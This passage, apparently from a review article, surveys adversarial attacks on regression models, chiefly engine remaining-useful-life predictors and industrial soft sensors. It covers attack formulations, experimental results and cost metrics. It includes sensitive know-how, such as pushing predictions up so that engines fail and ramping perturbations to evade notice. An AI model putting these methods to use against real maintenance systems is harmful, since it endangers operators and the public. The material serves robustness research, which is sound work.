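Here the left side is 11 and the right side is 4. The condition is easier to meet when |d| is small, so this trap is more likely with accurate models. The measured damage is then less than the budget allows, which makes the model look more robust than it is, in this case by more than half.

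Random restarts may not help much. A restart leads upward only if its starting point already puts the prediction above 64. Suppose the model has 560 inputs that all matter about equally. Moving all of them together by the full budget raises the prediction by 15 cycles, but in a random start the inputs move independently and mostly cancel out. Their typical combined effect is about 1/√(3 × 560) of the maximum, or 0.4 cycles. A start would have to be more than five times as large as that to cross the 2-cycle gap, so even thousands of restarts would probably all go down. They might also end at very similar losses. Mądry and colleagues took such clustering as a sign of a strong attack, but for a regression model it could just mean that every restart had gone the same way. (Restarts do better if a few inputs dominate, because there is less cancelling out.)

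A more reliable remedy is to run the attack twice, once to maximise the prediction and once to minimise it, and keep whichever result is further from the truth. As Peng and Yang's formula implies, the largest error is always at one end of the reachable range. Running both directions also avoids the zero-gradient problem, since ∇f(x) doesn't vanish just because the prediction is correct. The attacker needs the true value only to choose between the two results. For FGSM this adds little computation: one gradient gives both x + ε·sign(∇f(x)) and x − ε·sign(∇f(x)), and the attacker runs the model on each. For PGD it doubles the computation. Either search may still get stuck at a local maximum or minimum, so the result is a lower limit on the error an attacker could cause.

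Kim, Choi and Kim (2019) made the same correction for classifiers in *Understanding and Improving Virtual Adversarial Training*. They pointed out that if v is a dominant eigenvector, so is −v, and that the earlier method did not choose between them. Their version tests both and keeps the one that changes the output more.

### Several outputs

Some regression models output several numbers at once, such as the RUL of several components or a forecast for each of the next 24 hours. The gradient then becomes a table with one row for each output and one column for each input. This is the Jacobian matrix, written G here because J already stands for the objective. Near the clean input, f(x + δ) ≈ f(x) + Gδ. With d now a list of signed errors, the sum of the squared errors after an attack is approximately

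$$\lVert d \rVert_2^2 + 2d^{\top}G\delta + \lVert G\delta \rVert_2^2.$$

The first term is the error before the attack. FGSM uses only the middle term, which is zero when d is zero. The last term is the squared distance the outputs move, which doesn't depend on the true value. In the 62-cycle example with a true value of 60, the three terms are 4, 16 and 16, which add up to the squared error of 36. With a true value of 62, they are 0, 0 and 16. The zero-gradient problem therefore comes from the first-order approximation, and keeping the last term removes it. Balda and colleagues do this by assuming y ≈ f(x) and maximising ‖Gδ‖₂². The same group's earlier paper, *On Generation of Adversarial Examples using Convex Programming* (2018), measured the error relative to the clean prediction from the start.

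How hard this is depends on the budget. If it limits the Euclidean length of δ to ε, there is an exact solution,

$$\delta = \pm\,\varepsilon v,$$

where v is the top singular direction of G, the input direction that G stretches most. The plus-or-minus sign is the choice between up and down in a more general form. Both versions move the outputs equally far under the approximation, and the attacker has to test which one does more damage.

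The problem becomes much harder when the limit applies to each input value. The best δ still changes every input by the full amount allowed, so the attacker only has to choose the sign of each change. The signs of the gradient give the answer for a single output, but when there are several outputs, the best signs for one may be wrong for another. Suppose the three-sensor model also predicts the RUL of a second component, with a gradient of (10, 30, 20). The signs (+, −, +) raise the first prediction by 4 cycles and leave the second unchanged. The signs (+, +, +) raise the second by 3 cycles, the most it can move, but raise the first by only 1.5.

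Three inputs have only four sign patterns to compare, not counting reversed copies. The best is (+, −, +), which moves the pair of predictions a combined distance of 4 cycles, against 3.35 for (+, +, +). With 560 inputs there are about 10¹⁶⁸ patterns. Balda and colleagues note that the problem is NP-hard, which means that no known algorithm solves every case in a time that grows only as a power of the problem's size. It is closely related to MaxCut, the problem of splitting a network's nodes into two groups with as many links as possible between them. *A Unified Gradient Regularization Family for Adversarial Examples* (2015) had already called the exact solution "non-trivial" even for linear regression, because it requires maximising a convex, bowl-shaped function, which can have separate peaks at many corners of the permitted region.

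The best pattern is hard to find when the model has many outputs. With only two outputs, the best pattern always maximises some weighted combination of them. As the weights vary, the pattern changes only when one input's combined gradient crosses zero, so 560 inputs give at most 560 candidates, and a computer can try them all.

For larger problems, attackers use approximations. Semidefinite programming, a standard method for MaxCut, takes time proportional to the sixth power of the number of inputs. Balda and colleagues considered this too slow for large problems and proposed a greedy method instead. It sorts the inputs by their total influence on the outputs, gives the first a plus, then gives each of the others whichever sign reinforces the movement so far. On the two-component example this finds (+, −, +), though the method comes with no guarantee. *Art of singular vectors and universal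 adversarial perturbations* (2017) uses a generalised form of power iteration, which for this kind of budget repeatedly replaces δ with ε·sign(GᵀGδ). This method can get stuck. If it starts from (+, +, +) in the example, it never moves to the better pattern.

Storing G can also take too much memory. For a network that takes in and outputs colour images of 680 × 480 pixels, G would have about 8 × 10¹¹ entries. Balda and colleagues therefore also tested the random-point method, which does not store G. On a network that adds colour to grey images, taking many small steps with this method, rather than a single step, lowered output quality by an average of more than 10 decibels across only 20 images (10 decibels corresponds to a tenfold increase in mean squared error).

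### Trying both signs on tabular data

*An Adversarial Attacker for Neural Networks in Regression Problems* (Gupta, Pesquet-Popescu and colleagues, 2021) describes an attack for tabular data, where each example is a row of measurements. The attack first approximates the network by its Jacobian, assumes that the clean prediction is correct, and computes the change e that moves the output furthest. It then runs the actual network on x + e and x − e and keeps whichever gives the larger error against the true value, or against the clean prediction if the true value is unknown. Refining the result with projected gradient steps improved the attack only marginally.

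One version of the attack with a limit on the change to each input avoids the NP-hard problem by measuring damage by the single output that moves furthest, rather than the combined distance. The attacker then only has to find the row of G with the largest sum of absolute values and match the signs of the input changes to the signs in that row. For a model with one output, this is FGSM run in both directions.

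Gupta and colleagues tested four networks, which predict a power plant's electrical output, the quality of red wine, the age of abalone (a shellfish) and the arrival times of flights. The table gives mean absolute errors, in each dataset's own units, for a Euclidean budget of 0.1 on standardised inputs. The fourth column is the sum of the second and third.

| Dataset | Clean error | Average shift caused by the attack | Sum | Error under attack | Error under random noise |
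|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Power plant | 0.0064 | 0.0040 | 0.0104 | 0.0103 | 0.0065 |
| Red wine | 0.47 | 0.12 | 0.59 | 0.58 | 0.46–0.47 |
| Abalone | 1.68 | 0.72 | 2.40 | 2.40 | 1.68 |
| Flight arrival | 0.0092 | 0.0118 | 0.0210 | 0.0209 | 0.0096 |

The paper compares the attack only with random noise of the same size, which is a weak baseline because it improved some predictions, worsened others and hardly changed the average error. But the figures can also be used to check the theory. The error under attack can't exceed the clean error plus the shift, and it equals that sum only if the shift goes in the direction of the existing error. In all four rows it is within 2% of the sum, so nearly every shift must have gone in the direction in which the model was already wrong, except where the clean error was too small to make a difference. This agrees with the derivation for models that are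 close to linear within the budget.

It also means that the wrong-direction trap can have reduced the attack's error only slightly in these tests, but the budget was small. A Euclidean budget of 0.1 limits the length of the whole change, whereas Mode and Hoque allowed a change of 0.3 in every value of an 80-cycle window from 14 sensors, for a total length of up to about 10. The two studies may have scaled their data differently, but the gap is too large to assume safely that an RUL model stays close to linear under the larger attack. Trying both directions guards against the trap and takes little extra computation.

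## How is a prediction deliberately pushed up or down?

An attacker who wants a higher number can use the model's output itself as the objective. The upward attack maximises J = f and the downward attack maximises J = −f, so one FGSM step gives

$$x'_{\text{up}} = x + \varepsilon \cdot \text{sign}(\nabla f(x)), \qquad x'_{\text{down}} = x - \varepsilon \cdot \text{sign}(\nabla f(x)).$$

The upward and downward attacks change each input value by the same amount in opposite directions. Neither attack uses the true value, so both can still move the prediction when the clean prediction is correct. In the earlier three-sensor example, the clean prediction is 62 cycles; the upward step raises it to 66, and the downward step lowers it to 58.

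In *Are Time-Series Foundation Models Deployment-Ready?* (2025), the attacker measures error from the model's unaltered forecast. The formula's "attack direction" is +1 for away from a reference value and −1 for towards it, rather than up or down. *Temporally Unified Adversarial Perturbations for Time Series Forecasting* (2026) describes an earlier method in which a trained classifier picks +1 or −1 for each input. With f or −f, the attacker chooses the sign directly.

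Researchers have tested both directions on models that rate the quality of photographs. *Adversarial purification for no-reference image-quality metrics* (2024) defines the upward attack as maximising the model's score while keeping the altered image within a set distance of the original, and notes that the downward attack differs only in sign. *IOI* (2024) reversed the FGSM step inside a larger attack on one such model. The original attack raised scores by 7.32%, and the reversed one lowered them by 7.61%.

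A targeted attack can produce the same result as maximizing f if its target is far above any prediction the attack can reach. The gradient of −(f(x) − y_target)² is 2(y_target − f(x))∇f(x), which has the same signs as ∇f(x) as long as the prediction is below the target. FGSM, BIM and PGD use only the signs, so a target of 10,000 cycles produces exactly the same altered input.

### Ceilings and floors

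The up and down shifts are equal only if the model is close to linear within the budget. RUL predictors often aren't, because their training labels have a ceiling and a floor. If the labels stop at 125, training discourages the network from predicting much more than that, and its response to healthy readings becomes nearly flat. The engine from the earlier example, which fails after 192 cycles, spends about a third of its life at the cap, and during that time an upward attack can raise the prediction very little. Near failure, if the clean prediction is 6 cycles, a downward attack can subtract only 6 before the prediction turns negative and reveals the attack.

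A curve that levels off at both ends illustrates the effect. Let the prediction be 125/(1 + e⁻ᶻ), where z is a weighted sum of the readings, and suppose the budget can move z by 1 in either direction:

| Clean prediction | After downward attack | After upward attack |
|---|---|---|
| 119.1 | 110.1 | 122.8 |
| 62.5 | 33.6 | 91.4 |
| 5.9 | 2.2 | 14.9 |

Near the ceiling, the prediction falls by 9.0 cycles but rises by only 3.7, while near the floor it falls by 3.7 and rises by 9.0. The gradient at the clean input doesn't show this difference, since in the first row it implies a shift of 5.6 cycles in either direction. Real networks may not follow this curve. Abdullah's network has a linear last layer, so it has no hard limit at either end and can only learn from the data where to level off. If the software clips predictions at 0 or 125, the gradient of the clipped prediction is zero beyond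 the limit, and the attacker has to use the unclipped prediction instead.

Models may overestimate RUL near failure even without an attack. Those in *FedCMAPSS* (2026), a benchmark for RUL models that several parties train without pooling their data, tended to do so slightly. A downward attack can therefore lower the prediction a little further before it reaches zero than the true RUL would suggest.

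Image-quality scores also have limited scales. *Black-box Adversarial Attacks Against Image Quality Assessment Models* (2024) gives examples of one photograph's score falling from 8.52 to 0.25 and another's rising from 3.44 to 9.72. Each score moves away from the nearer end of the scale, so neither example shows how far a high score could be raised. To account for the available room, *Exploring Vulnerabilities of No-Reference Image Quality Assessment Models* (2024) counts an upward attack as successful at level γ if it covers more than a fraction γ of the distance from the clean prediction to the highest score in the dataset. If the same rule were applied to remaining useful life with γ = 0.5 and a ceiling of 125 cycles, a prediction of 110 would have to pass 117.5, and a prediction of 40 would have to pass 82.5.

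### Lifting a prediction by a fixed margin

The objective f has no stopping point, so the attack uses whatever budget it has. In *White-Box Target Attack for EEG-Based BCI Regression Problems*, Meng, Lin and colleagues add one. Their loss, which the attacker minimises, is

$$\ell(x') = \max\big(f(x) + t - f(x'),\; 0\big),$$

where t is the rise the attacker wants. Until the prediction has risen by t, the gradient of this loss is −∇f(x'), so reducing the loss means taking ordinary upward steps. Once the rise reaches t, both the loss and its gradient are zero and the attack stops.

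They use this loss in two attacks. IFGSM-R is BIM with ℓ as the loss. CW-R, which they adapted from a 2017 attack on classifiers by Carlini and Wagner, looks for the smallest sufficient change by minimising

$$\lVert x' - x \rVert_2 + c \cdot \ell(x').$$

The weight c sets how much the missing part of the rise counts relative to the size of the change. In a linear model, moving the input a distance s along the gradient adds s to the first term and subtracts c·s·‖∇f‖₂ from the second. The best choice is therefore to change nothing if c is below 1/‖∇f‖₂ and to go all the way to the margin if c is above it. The attacker doesn't know the right value of c for a neural network, so CW-R tries nine values, lowering c after a success and raising it after a failure, and keeps the smallest change that worked.

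In the three-sensor example, the smallest change that raises the prediction by 4 cycles is (0.065, −0.041, 0.024), with a Euclidean length of 0.081. FGSM raised it by the same amount with (0.05, −0.05, 0.05), which has a length of 0.087. CW-R changes the most influential sensor the most, and because it doesn't limit the change to each sensor, that sensor's change of 0.065 can exceed FGSM's limit of 0.05.

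Meng and colleagues tested both attacks on models that estimate drivers' drowsiness and people's reaction times from brain waves, with t = 0.2. Both succeeded on about 99 to 100% of inputs. The following results are for a small neural network that estimated drowsiness and was trained and tested on the same person's data, averaged over 15 people:

| | Mean output | RMSE | Size of the change |
|---|---|---|---|
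| No attack | 0.372 | 0.136 | – |
| CW-R | 0.572 | 0.237 | 0.59 |
| IFGSM-R | 0.617 | 0.279 | 1.73 |
| Random noise | 0.372 | 0.136 | 1.87 |

CW-R moved predictions almost exactly to the margin. The RMSE under CW-R is close to 0.242, the value expected from adding 0.2 to every prediction if the original errors averaged zero. IFGSM-R overshot the margin by 0.045 on average, probably because each step changes every input value at once and can push the prediction well past the margin. Slightly larger noise never succeeded.

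Meng and colleagues state the problem in terms of the true value, but both algorithms measure the margin t from the clean prediction, so reaching the margin guarantees a shift in the prediction but not a larger error. If a model predicts 50 cycles for an engine with 60 left, an attack with t = 5 raises the prediction to 55 and halves the error. To guarantee an overestimate, the attacker would need to know the true value or use a margin larger than any likely underestimate.

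Meng and colleagues warn that an attacker could lower a drowsiness estimate so that a tired driver keeps driving, but the reported attacks all raise the output. The loss for a downward attack is max(f(x') − f(x) + t, 0), and a model whose outputs are already near their minimum might resist such an attack better.

### Keeping the prediction within bounds

A margin sets a minimum shift. To keep the result believable, an attacker may also want a maximum. The penalty that Heinrich and colleagues use for this has a weight of 1,000, and a single prediction shows why it has to be large. Take an upper bound b and square both the error and the excess over the bound:

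$$J(x') = (f(x') - y)^2 - \lambda \, \max\big(0,\, f(x') - b\big)^2.$$

If the model overestimates to begin with, maximising the first term pushes the prediction up. Above b, the penalty pushes it back, and the two balance where

$$f(x') - b = \frac{b - y}{\lambda - 1}.$$

For a true value of 55 and a bound of 66, a weight of 2 would let the prediction overshoot the bound by 11 cycles, if the budget allowed it. A weight of 10 reduces the overshoot to 1.2 cycles, and a weight of 1,000 reduces it to about 0.01. With a weight of 1 or less, there is no balance point, and the prediction keeps rising until the budget runs out.

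The squared-error term still pushes the prediction further in the direction of the existing error, so if the model underestimates, the attack will drive the prediction to the lower bound instead. An attacker who wants an overestimate can replace the squared error with the model's output and maximise f(x') − λ·max(0, f(x') − b). Any λ above 1 then works, because above b the penalty grows faster than f(x'). Fixed-size steps will move the prediction back and forth across b, so the last steps should be small.

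A penalty can't move a prediction into a range that no perturbation within the budget can produce. Heinrich and colleagues tried to force wind-power forecasts into each of four bands, from 0–25% to 75–100% of installed capacity, and scored robustness from 0 (very vulnerable) to 1 (very robust). A convolutional network forecasting for all of Germany scored 0.10 or less in every band, while LSTMs forecasting for single wind farms scored at least 0.78. The difference was just as large when the attack had no target band and only maximised the error. This attack raised the convolutional network's RMSE from 5.2% to 46.2% of capacity, but the LSTMs' only from 12.9% to 15.3%.

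*Adversarial Regression for Detecting Attacks in Cyber-Physical Systems* (2018) limits the sensor readings instead. The system it studies has an anomaly detector that predicts each sensor's reading from the others. The attacker tries to maximise or minimise the reported value of a critical sensor, such as a temperature sensor. Each false reading must stay within that sensor's alarm threshold of the detector's prediction, and the attacker can alter only a fixed number of sensors. Both limits are hard constraints rather than penalties, and the paper proves that the resulting optimisation problem is NP-hard.

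### Soft sensors and mirrored outputs

A soft sensor is a model that estimates a hard-to-measure quantity from quantities that are easier to measure. *Adversarial Robustness Enhancement for Deep Learning-Based Soft Sensors* (Guo, Chen and colleagues, 2024) studies one that estimates a quality measure for growing silicon crystals from eight readings, including heater power and crystal diameter. Engineers and control systems act on the estimate as they would on a real reading, so an attacker who changes it can make them take a specific action.

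In *Adversarial Attacks on Neural-Network-Based Soft Sensors*, Kong and Ge (2022) designed two algorithms for pushing predictions up or down, called "directly attack output". The name suggests that the objective is the output itself, f or −f, rather than an error. Kong and Ge argue that these attacks are better concealed than earlier ones and more likely to trick technicians into taking the wrong action. According to Guo and colleagues, tests of an iterative version on ammonia production indicated that false predictions could lead operators to unnecessarily cut the supply of materials or lower the reaction temperature. Operators would make such mistakes only if the prediction were wrong in the direction that calls for those actions.

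Researchers still use the iterative version as a test attack. Guo, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Enhancing Adversarial Robustness of Deep Learning-Based Soft Sensors*, applied it to a model of how heat deforms a rotor. Small perturbations raised the undefended model's mean absolute error by about 8%, from 0.0391 to 0.0421.

Guo, Chen and colleagues' own attack uses a second model, based on physical knowledge, in place of the unknown true value. Its objective includes a barrier, a small constant divided by the gap between the two models' predictions. The barrier grows without limit as the attacked prediction approaches the physical model's prediction, whereas Heinrich's penalty takes effect only after a prediction has crossed a bound. With small enough steps, a prediction that starts above the physical model's therefore stays above it. The sign of the squared-gap term may be a misprint, because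 the printed formula makes the objective larger when the squared gap is small, although the attack is meant to maximise error.

Chen, Zhu and He (2024) introduced a "mirror output attack" and a "translation mirror output attack" in *Adversarial Attacks for Neural Network-Based Industrial Soft Sensors*. Judging by their names, the first seems to reflect a series of predictions about some level, so that high values become low and low values become high. The second probably also shifts the reflected series.

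Kortmann and Cramer (2026), in *Does Demand Response Increase Vulnerability to Cyber Attacks by Adversarial Data Modifications?*, give a formula for a mirror target of their own. They attacked a network that forecasts the next day's 24 hourly electricity prices, which a factory uses to schedule production for the cheapest hours. The target for hour i is

$$y_{\text{target},i} = \mu - 3\,\big(f_i(x) - \mu\big),$$

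where μ is the day's mean forecast. If the mean is 80 euros, an hour forecast at 100 gets a target of 20, and an hour forecast at 60 gets 140. The attacker pushes the expensive hours down and the cheap hours up, and needs only the model's own forecast to decide which is which.

For comparison, Kortmann and Cramer ran an error-maximising attack that used the clean forecast plus a little random noise in place of the true prices. It moved the forecasts two to three times as far as the mirror attack did, by both mean squared and mean absolute error, but did far less financial damage. In the most flexible factory they simulated, scheduling by price saved 8.3% of electricity costs. At an attack strength of 0.5, roughly half a standard deviation, the mirror attack eliminated that saving, while the factory still clearly saved money under the error-maximising attack. At a strength of 0.1, which they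 considered the most an attacker could use without being noticed, the error-maximising attack hardly affected costs.

The error-maximising attack tended to push all 24 prices the same way. Kortmann and Cramer attribute its small effect to the fact that scaling every price by the same factor leaves the cheapest schedule unchanged. In their basic model, adding the same amount to every price doesn't change the cheapest schedule either. The factory must use a fixed total amount of electricity each day, so adding 10 euros to every hourly price raises the cost of every possible schedule equally.

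Whether a uniform shift is harmless depends on how the predictions are used. If a workshop services engines in order of predicted RUL, adding 20 cycles to every prediction doesn't change the order, and a mirrored set of predictions would do more damage. If the workshop instead services each engine when its predicted RUL falls below 30 cycles, the same shift delays every repair.

### A universal attack built to overpredict

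In *Universal Adversarial Attack on Deep Learning Based Prognostics*, Basak, Rathore and colleagues (2021) pushed RUL predictions up. They chose overprediction because it can lead to engine failure, whereas underprediction mainly adds maintenance costs. Their attack adds the same pattern U to every window, so the attacker can prepare the pattern in advance.

They used Mode and Hoque's trained LSTM and GRU networks for FD001, with 14 sensors rescaled to run from 0 to 1. The windows cover 80 cycles, so U consists of 1,120 numbers. It has to meet two conditions:

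$$|U_i| \le \varepsilon \;\text{ for every } i, \qquad P\big(f(x+U) > (1+\alpha)\,y\big) \ge R.$$

Basak and colleagues set ε to 0.01, α to 0.1 and R to 0.99. In words, no value may change by more than 1% of its sensor's range, and at least 99% of predictions should end up more than 10% above the true value. The algorithm works as follows:

1. Start with U = 0.
2. Take a window whose true RUL is known and add U to it. If the prediction is already more than 10% too high, move on to the next window.
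3. If not, find the smallest further change, along the gradient of the loss, that takes the prediction over the threshold, and add it to U.
4. Cut any value of U that exceeds the budget back to ±ε.
5. After a full pass through the data, stop if 99% of the windows are over the threshold. Otherwise shuffle the windows and repeat, for up to three passes.

Taken literally, step 3 fails for underestimates, because the gradient of the squared error then points towards even lower predictions. The code must have allowed backward steps or used the gradient of f. Step 4 can also undo part of the change that step 3 has just found, and a change made for one window may lower the prediction for another. The 99% is therefore a goal, which the attack did not reach on the test data:

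| Pattern added to the windows | LSTM: share overpredicted by more than 10% | GRU: share overpredicted by more than 10% | LSTM: mean absolute percentage error | GRU: mean absolute percentage error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 28.41% | 20.87% | 14.66% | 13.63% |
| Computed on the LSTM | 86.86% | 81.27% | 48.33% | 44.15% |
| Computed on the GRU | 85.05% | 81.50% | 46.69% | 43.88% |

In the row without an attack, more than a quarter of the LSTM's predictions and a fifth of the GRU's already met the criterion for a successful attack. The attack added 58 percentage points for the LSTM and 61 for the GRU. If every prediction that was already too high stayed too high, the attack pushed about 82% of the LSTM's remaining predictions and 77% of the GRU's over the threshold. These are still large effects for a change of 0.01, one thirtieth of the budget that Mode and Hoque used on the same networks.

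The threshold also rises with the true RUL. Basak and colleagues made it relative because a small overestimate can be disastrous near the end of an engine's life. With 100 cycles left, a prediction must exceed 110 to count as a success, but with 10 left it only has to exceed 11, so an ordinary error of 2 cycles is enough. Healthy engines are harder to push over the threshold if the model was trained on labels capped at 125, because for any true RUL above about 114 the prediction must exceed every training label. The success rate therefore combines windows that are very easy to push over the threshold with others that may be almost impossible.

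A pattern computed on one network worked almost as well on the other. On the GRU, the LSTM's pattern produced a slightly larger percentage error than the GRU's own. As in Mode and Hoque's transfer tests, though, both networks had learned from the same engines, so the attacker still needed suitable data. Basak and colleagues did not try to push predictions down, so their results don't show whether these networks are equally vulnerable in that direction. More recently, *ConfGuard* (2026), a system for checking the decisions of AI maintenance agents, used the attack as its source of false sensor readings.

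### Choosing between the designs

The designs differ in what the attacker must know, what a successful attack guarantees and what might reveal the attack. Every design in the table also requires the gradient of the target model or of a substitute.

| Design | Other information needed | What a success guarantees | What could look odd in the output |
|---|---|---|---|
| Upward or downward (f or −f) | The clean input | A shift in the chosen direction, of no particular size | Values above the cap or below zero |
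| Margin | The clean input and a margin t | A shift of at least t from the clean prediction | A sudden jump when the attack begins |
| Error with penalised bounds | The clean input, the bounds, and the true value or a stand-in | A prediction inside the bounds or very close to them | Many predictions at the same bound |
| Mirror target | The clean inputs for the whole series | Predictions closer to the mirrored series | A series that rises when it should fall |
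| Basak and colleagues' universal pattern | Past records with known RUL, but no live readings | An overestimate of more than 10% for some share of inputs | A shift that varies from window to window |

An attack may be easier to notice in an engine's series of predictions than in any single one. A clean RUL prediction should fall by about one per cycle once wear is visible. A mirrored series would rise instead, and a fixed upper bound could hold the prediction at 66 for weeks. Transferred attacks may be even easier to notice. Guo, Chen and colleagues report that when attackers computed altered inputs on a substitute soft sensor, the target's false predictions fluctuated more and looked less plausible.

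After an initial jump, a margin attack leaves the downward slope of the predicted RUL unchanged. An attacker could avoid the jump by increasing the margin t gradually. If t grows by half a cycle with each operating cycle, the predicted RUL still falls steadily, but at half the normal rate, and after 40 cycles it is 20 cycles higher than it would have been.

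## Why does it matter whether remaining life is overestimated or underestimated?

If a model overestimates an engine's RUL, the operator postpones maintenance that the engine needs, and the engine may fail in service. If the model underestimates it, the operator pays for unnecessary work on a healthy engine and loses the use of the engine in the meantime. Su and Fang (2026), in *A Multi-head Attention Fusion Network for Industrial Prognostics under Discrete Operational Conditions*, expect such early predictions to raise maintenance costs only slightly.

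Slightly underestimating one engine's remaining useful life (RUL) may do little harm, but a fleet-wide underestimate could be expensive. Suppose that engines last 200 cycles and a workshop overhauls each one when its predicted RUL reaches 30. An attacker who lowers every prediction by 20 cycles shortens the time between overhauls from 170 cycles to 150. When the attack begins, every engine with 30 to 50 cycles left also becomes due for overhaul at once. If the engines' ages are evenly spread, that is about 12% of the fleet, which may be more than the workshop can handle.

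### The NASA score

The usual measure of this asymmetry dates from 2008. Saxena, Goebel and colleagues, in *Damage Propagation Modeling for Aircraft Engine Run-to-Failure Simulation*, described how they had simulated the wear of turbofan engines, and a conference used the data for a competition. Ramasso and Saxena (2014), in *Performance Benchmarking and Analysis of Prognostic Methods for CMAPSS Datasets*, trace the competition's scoring function to that paper. For a signed error d, the predicted minus the true RUL, the score is

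$$S(d) = \begin{cases} e^{d/10} - 1 & \text{if } d \ge 0, \\ e^{-d/13} - 1 & \text{if } d < 0. \end{cases}$$

The total score is the sum of all the engines' scores. According to NASA's *Prognostics Data Challenge*, lower totals are better and perfect predictions would score zero.

| Size of the error | Score if overestimated | Score if underestimated | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 cycles | 0.65 | 0.47 | 1.4 |
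| 20 cycles | 6.39 | 3.66 | 1.7 |
| 50 cycles | 147 | 46 | 3.2 |

The ratio between the penalties for an overestimate and an underestimate of the same size grows with the size of the error. However, an overestimate always scores the same as an underestimate 1.3 times as large, because 13/10 = 1.3. For example, a prediction 20 cycles too high is as bad as one 26 cycles too low.

Because the score grows exponentially with the error, a few engines can dominate the total. One overestimate of 68 cycles adds almost 900 points. For example, Ramasso and Saxena report that the best total in the 2008 competition was 512 on the 218 test engines and 5,636 on the 435 engines of the final round. The score per engine was 5.5 times as high in the final round, although the RMSE rose only from 12.4 to 23.4 cycles.

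One of the three winning teams capped its RUL estimates to reduce the risk of a heavy penalty for late predictions. The organisers had changed the distribution of true RULs in the final round, partly to catch methods that relied on such caps. Avoiding the penalty was therefore an early reason to cap predictions, besides the lack of visible wear in healthy engines.

### Training and tuning for unequal costs

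Some researchers now build the asymmetry into the model. Abdullah used the NASA score as the training loss and reports that most errors on FD001 were underestimates, as intended. The mean error was +1.12 cycles, a slight overestimate, but with 100 test engines and a standard deviation of 17.5 cycles, it is statistically indistinguishable from zero. Abdullah also gives two sets of results, with total scores of 922 and 1,167. Lower scores are better, yet he calls the second "superior" to the roughly 980 of a network trained on squared error.

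Su and Fang kept the squared error but gave overestimates a larger weight:

$$L = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \Big[\lambda_{\text{late}} \max(0, d_i)^2 + \lambda_{\text{early}} \max(0, -d_i)^2\Big], \qquad \lambda_{\text{late}} > \lambda_{\text{early}}.$$

They don't give the weights' values. On FD002, the C-MAPSS subset with six operating conditions, their network had an RMSE of 13.96 cycles and a score of 905, against 14.02 and 971 for the best earlier method. They take the larger improvement in the score as a sign that the network avoids late predictions. It could also mean that the network made fewer large errors, early or late, and comparing two different networks can't isolate the effect of the loss. For one engine, they show a predicted failure slightly before the actual one and call this bias desirable.

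Asymmetry can also enter through the choice of hyperparameters, which are settings fixed before training, such as the number of layers. In *Calibrating Prediction Timeliness Through Multi-Objective Hyperparameter Optimization for Remaining Useful Life Prediction*, Hakyemez and Gökhan (2026) tuned five types of model for the highest R² (the share of the variation in true RUL that the predictions explain), the lowest NASA score, or both. On C-MAPSS, the average R² was about 0.89 in all three cases. The percentages of overestimates and underestimates differed by about 9 points with either objective alone and 6 points with both.

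This split is more even, but not necessarily safer. The measure ignores the size of the errors, and an operator who fears late predictions would want more underestimates than overestimates. Tuning for the score didn't reliably lower it either. On FD002, models tuned for the score averaged a score of 960 on the test engines, while those tuned for R² averaged 796. A likely reason is that the choice of settings depended on only 39 validation engines, so one or two large errors could have decided it.

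The objectives conflicted more on records from real hard disks, where tuning for the score halved it, from about 55,400 to 27,600, but reduced R² from 0.34 to 0.22. These figures need some caution because the RMSE also fell, from 13.7 to 11.8 days, and a lower R² should go with a higher RMSE on the same true values. None of the three papers tested its models under attack.

### The score as an attacker's objective

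An attacker might use the same score as the quantity to maximise. Let r be the signed error of the clean prediction, and suppose the budget can move the prediction by up to s cycles either way, where s is larger than the existing error. Pushing up gives an error of r + s, and pushing down gives r − s, an underestimate of s − r cycles. The upward attack scores higher when

$$\frac{r+s}{10} > \frac{s-r}{13},$$

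which simplifies to

$$r > -\frac{3s}{23}.$$

Suppose a model underestimates an engine's RUL by 2 cycles and an attacker can shift the prediction by up to 20. The model's error of −2 is above the break-even point of −60/23, or about −2.6, so pushing up gives the worse score. The upward attack produces an error of +18 and a score of 5.05, while the downward attack produces an error of −22 and a score of 4.43. Under squared error, the downward attack is worse, at 484 compared with 324.

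As with squared error, gradient ascent on the score still starts by lowering the prediction here, so the attacker has to try both directions and compare the final scores.

The choice between squared error and the NASA score therefore matters only for slight underestimates, of less than 2.6 cycles here. If a model's errors follow a normal distribution around zero with a standard deviation of 15 cycles, about 7% of engines are in that range. For all the others, both measures increase most when the attack pushes the prediction further in the direction it is already wrong. An attacker maximising the NASA score would push about 43% of predictions down, even though the score is supposed to reflect the danger of late predictions. For example, if the clean prediction is 15 cycles too low, the upward attack gives an error of +5 and a score of 0.65, and the downward attack gives −35 and a score of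 13.8.

The result depends on the exchange rate of 1.3. Suppose instead that an overestimate is as bad as an underestimate k times as large. The break-even point then becomes

$$r = -s\,\frac{k-1}{k+1}.$$

With k = 1.3 this gives −3s/23 again. For Su and Fang's loss, k is the square root of λ_late/λ_early. If an airline considered being one cycle late as bad as being ten cycles early, the break-even point for a 20-cycle shift would be −16.4 cycles, and the attacker would push only 14% of predictions down.

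An attack may also be able to move the prediction further in one direction than the other. If it can raise the prediction by a or lower it by b, the upward attack gives a worse (higher) NASA score when r > (10b − 13a)/23. In the earlier example of a prediction near the training cap, the budget could raise it by 3.7 cycles or lower it by 9.0. The break-even point is then r = +1.8 cycles, so even a prediction that is already 1 cycle too high scores worse after a downward attack.

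### When harm depends on a maintenance threshold

The constants 10 and 13 are conventions from a competition and don't measure what any particular operator loses. Ramasso and Saxena warn that there may be no universal metric, and that the choice should depend on the application. In the final round of the competition, the winner's mean absolute error was 16.2 cycles and the runner-up's was 15.4, so a different metric could have reversed their places.

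The score also doesn't account for the true RUL. An overestimate of 10 cycles adds 1.72 to the score whether the engine has 100 cycles left or 5, though an engine with 5 left is in far more danger. And the score keeps growing exponentially with the overestimate, even though once a late prediction has led to an engine failure, a still later one wouldn't cause another.

The cost of an error depends on the decision it changes. Suppose an airline inspects each engine every 40 cycles and overhauls it if the predicted RUL is 45 cycles or less. Each cycle of life left at overhaul costs 1 unit, and a failure in service costs 1,000 units. Without the attack, the predictions are exactly right, and the attack affects only one inspection.

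| True RUL | Attacked prediction | NASA score | What the attack changes | Extra cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90 | 120 | 19.1 | Nothing | 0 |
| 90 | 50 | 20.7 | Nothing | 0 |
| 60 | 44 | 2.4 | Overhaul now instead of at the next inspection | 40 |
| 43 | 51 | 1.2 | Overhaul at the next inspection, with 3 cycles left | −40 |
| 38 | 46 | 1.2 | Failure 2 cycles before the next inspection | 962 |

The attacks with the two highest scores do no harm because the prediction stays on the same side of the threshold. In the last two rows, the attack adds 8 cycles to the prediction and prevents an overhaul. The engine with 43 cycles left lasts until the next inspection, so the airline saves money, but the one with 38 left fails before then.

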